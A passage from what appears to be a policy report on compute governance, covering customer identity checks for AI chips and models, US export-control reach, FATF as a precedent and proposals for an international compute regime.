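- limit what people can do with a credential from a state it doesn't trust
- ask for evidence from a second country, such as a residence permit

Suppose a company normally gets 200 new accounts a week from one country and then gets 4,000. It could pause sign-ups from that country and investigate. But it couldn't do this if users' wallets hid the issuing country, as Maria's did in the example of a pseudonymous credential. Hiding the country protects honest users' privacy, but it makes most sense when the company is willing to trust every issuer on its list equally.

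Evidence from a second country would work against an issuer acting alone, since a German residence permit, for example, means that German officials have also checked the person. But it would be unfair to honest people who have never lived abroad. It could not distinguish a dissident in Moscow from an intelligence officer if both have only Russian documents.

### How far American rules reach

The United States doesn't claim general authority over a Malaysian data centre, but it does claim authority over many of the things inside. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) lists what US export law covers:

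- everything inside the United States
- goods of US origin, wherever they are
- foreign goods with enough American content
- some foreign goods made directly with American technology or software

An American chip therefore remains under US export law after a company in Malaysia has bought it. The US can enforce this broad claim most easily before the chip leaves the country. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is. The rule excludes qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States, though the exporter has to report those sales. For other buyers, the US government can now ask for evidence about a data centre and its customers before it grants a licence.

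After chips are delivered, the main threat against a data centre is to refuse it more. This works well against a company that wants to keep growing, but much less well against one that already has all the chips it needs for the next three years.

The US government can also work through American companies. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to certify every year how they and their foreign resellers identified customers, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024). Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties. The department could have fined an American provider for continuing to supply a noncompliant reseller in Jakarta, instead of prosecuting the reseller itself. Foreign providers that neither resell American services nor use American chips would have been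 out of reach.

Other countries' laws can conflict with American ones. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures against the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Since 2021, Chinese rules have let the ministry forbid companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. If it forbade compliance with the November rule, a data centre with customers in both countries might be unable to obey both governments.

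EU and US law also conflict over identity evidence. EU privacy law restricts companies from handing personal data to a foreign authority unless an international agreement supports the demand. But US law lets American courts order American cloud providers to produce data they hold abroad. American investigators' access to a copy of a director's passport stored in a Helsinki data centre may therefore depend on whether an American company runs the centre.

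Congress may soon add to these powers. Congressional leaders plan to put three chip bills, including language on remote access, into the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Nvidia has also announced that cloud customers outside the United States will have to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

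Tracking a chip's location helps against smuggling but doesn't show who is using the chip. In the deal shown in the table, the tracker would correctly report that every chip was in Malaysia while engineers in China trained a model on them.

### The Financial Action Task Force as a precedent

According to BIS (2026), the US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The Treasury also leads the US delegation to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has spent more than 35 years getting countries to adopt similar customer checks for banks. The FATF has only about 40 members and cannot make law, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

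FATF publishes 40 recommendations, including rules on identifying customers and their beneficial owners. Experts from other countries review each government. They grade how closely its laws follow the recommendations and, separately, use 11 outcomes to grade how well the system works in practice. The second grade matters because a country can pass a good law and never enforce it.

FATF can put countries that do badly on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for those that have agreed to fix specific problems by a deadline. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and FATF tells its members to take measures against some of them. In 2025 the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Being on either list hurts a country largely because banks elsewhere become more cautious about doing business with it.

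There is good evidence that governments respond to being listed. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were faster than others to make terrorist financing a crime. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being put on the grey list reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The prospect of such a loss gives governments a strong incentive to pass a law. However, Fracassi and colleagues studied FATF's reviews and found that stricter rules had no measurable effect on the underlying crimes.

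FATF has also been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the country never went on the grey list. FATF raised the grade in 2024 because of a new US register of company owners, but in 2025 the US government exempted every American company from the register.

A similar body for compute could set a common threshold for checking customers, review how each country applied it and publish a list of the countries that did badly. Chip suppliers would then be cautious about selling to those countries, as foreign banks are about dealing with countries on the financial list. This might work better than it does in finance, because only a few companies supply advanced chips and nearly every large data centre needs them. The body would also give Malaysia published criteria to meet and a way to get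 off the list.

The comparison with anti-money-laundering enforcement is weaker for access to models. A bank cut off from dollars and euros is in serious trouble, but a company that hosts open-weight models can do without American AI companies. FATF also had both China and Russia as members for many years, though it suspended Russia in 2023. Governments broadly agreed that money laundering was bad, but they don't agree that Chinese companies should have less compute.

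### Where refused users go

People turned away by an AI company can try a competitor with weaker checks, buy from an unapproved reseller or use an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. People refused computing power have fewer alternatives, because very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas anyone can copy a model file. They can still look for a data centre in a country with looser rules, or use Chinese chips.

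Supporters of identity checks argue that a delay of some months is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to fix security flaws. How much this helps depends on how fast the defenders work. For example, a new model might be able to find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software six months before an equally capable open-weight model comes out.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Flaws left after six months |
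|---|---|
| 15% | about 377 |
| 3% | about 833 |

The delay protects hospitals from most of the attacks at the faster rate, but at the slower rate it achieves little unless somebody also pays for more engineers. The benefit would be smaller in both cases if attackers used a borrowed account to get around the check early.

The delay also recurs, because by the time an open model catches up with this year's closed model, there will be a newer closed model to protect. Checks can lengthen each delay too, if they make closed models harder to copy. If copying had shortened the gap from nine months to six, stopping it would give defenders another three months each time. Outsiders can hope for this gain but can't estimate it, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

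Critics argue that the checks mainly burden honest users. A serious attacker will try to find a reseller or run an open model, while a student without a passport may give up. Refusing suspicious customers can also make attackers harder to detect. An AI company can read what a suspicious customer asks its model and warn the police, but nobody monitors a model that runs on someone's own computer. If the company refuses whole countries, honest developers there will build on Chinese models instead, bringing customers and revenue to the makers of those models.

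The case for ID checks on closed models depends on the task. If an open model can already write a good enough phishing email, requiring ID before a closed model will write one only inconveniences people. But if the closed model can find flaws that no open model can, having to wait six months for open models to catch up is a significant setback for an attacker. A company could compare its model with the best open one on each dangerous task and drop the check wherever the difference had disappeared, so that honest users wouldn't face checks that no longer protected anyone.

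The critics' case is weaker for compute, because refused customers still need thousands of chips and may take months to move to another provider. But the restrictions may help Chinese chipmakers catch up.

### Proposals for an international compute regime

The November rule is one possible model, in which the United States sets the terms because it controls the chips. The rule already applies and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. But inspections abroad need help from local police, and a government that had no say in the rule may not make inspections a priority.

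Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a model closer to FATF in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries, not individual companies. Member countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to those countries. Each government would check customers in its own country using its own digital ID and company register, and the international body would review how well it did so. This would suit countries with widely different identity systems. The scheme could also start with a few countries, because each new member would give outsiders a stronger reason to join.

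*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide "pause button" that could stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute, with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as examples. It mentions 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, and 10^20 operations per second as a possible limit for a group of chips. A group at that limit could reach the ceiling in about 28 hours, so annual inspections would be far too infrequent. The proposal therefore includes limits built into the chips, such as licences that a chip needs to keep working. It also includes a global chip registry and identity checks on buyers of compute.

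| Model | What gives it force | Who checks customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | Control over American chips | Exporters and data centres | Depends on help from governments that had no say |
| Certifying countries | Trade with certified countries | Each government, under international review | Powerful countries may ignore a bad review |
| Global pause button | Limits in the chips, and inspections | Sellers of chips and compute, with a global registry | Needs untested hardware and agreement between rivals |

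Identity matters least in the third model. A chip with a fixed limit stops there no matter who has rented it, so using a hired director or a shell company doesn't get around the limit. However, some of the hardware this requires isn't ready, according to the proposal itself, and the chips already in data centres don't have it. Until most of those chips have been replaced, a global ceiling would depend on knowing who was using them.

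Certifying countries looks like the most realistic way to extend the present rules, since governments have already accepted something similar for banks. The United States and China would still have to decide whether to let foreign reviewers judge them. If China stayed out, the certifying body could make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in member countries, but it would have no influence over data centres in China or the models that Chinese laboratories give away.
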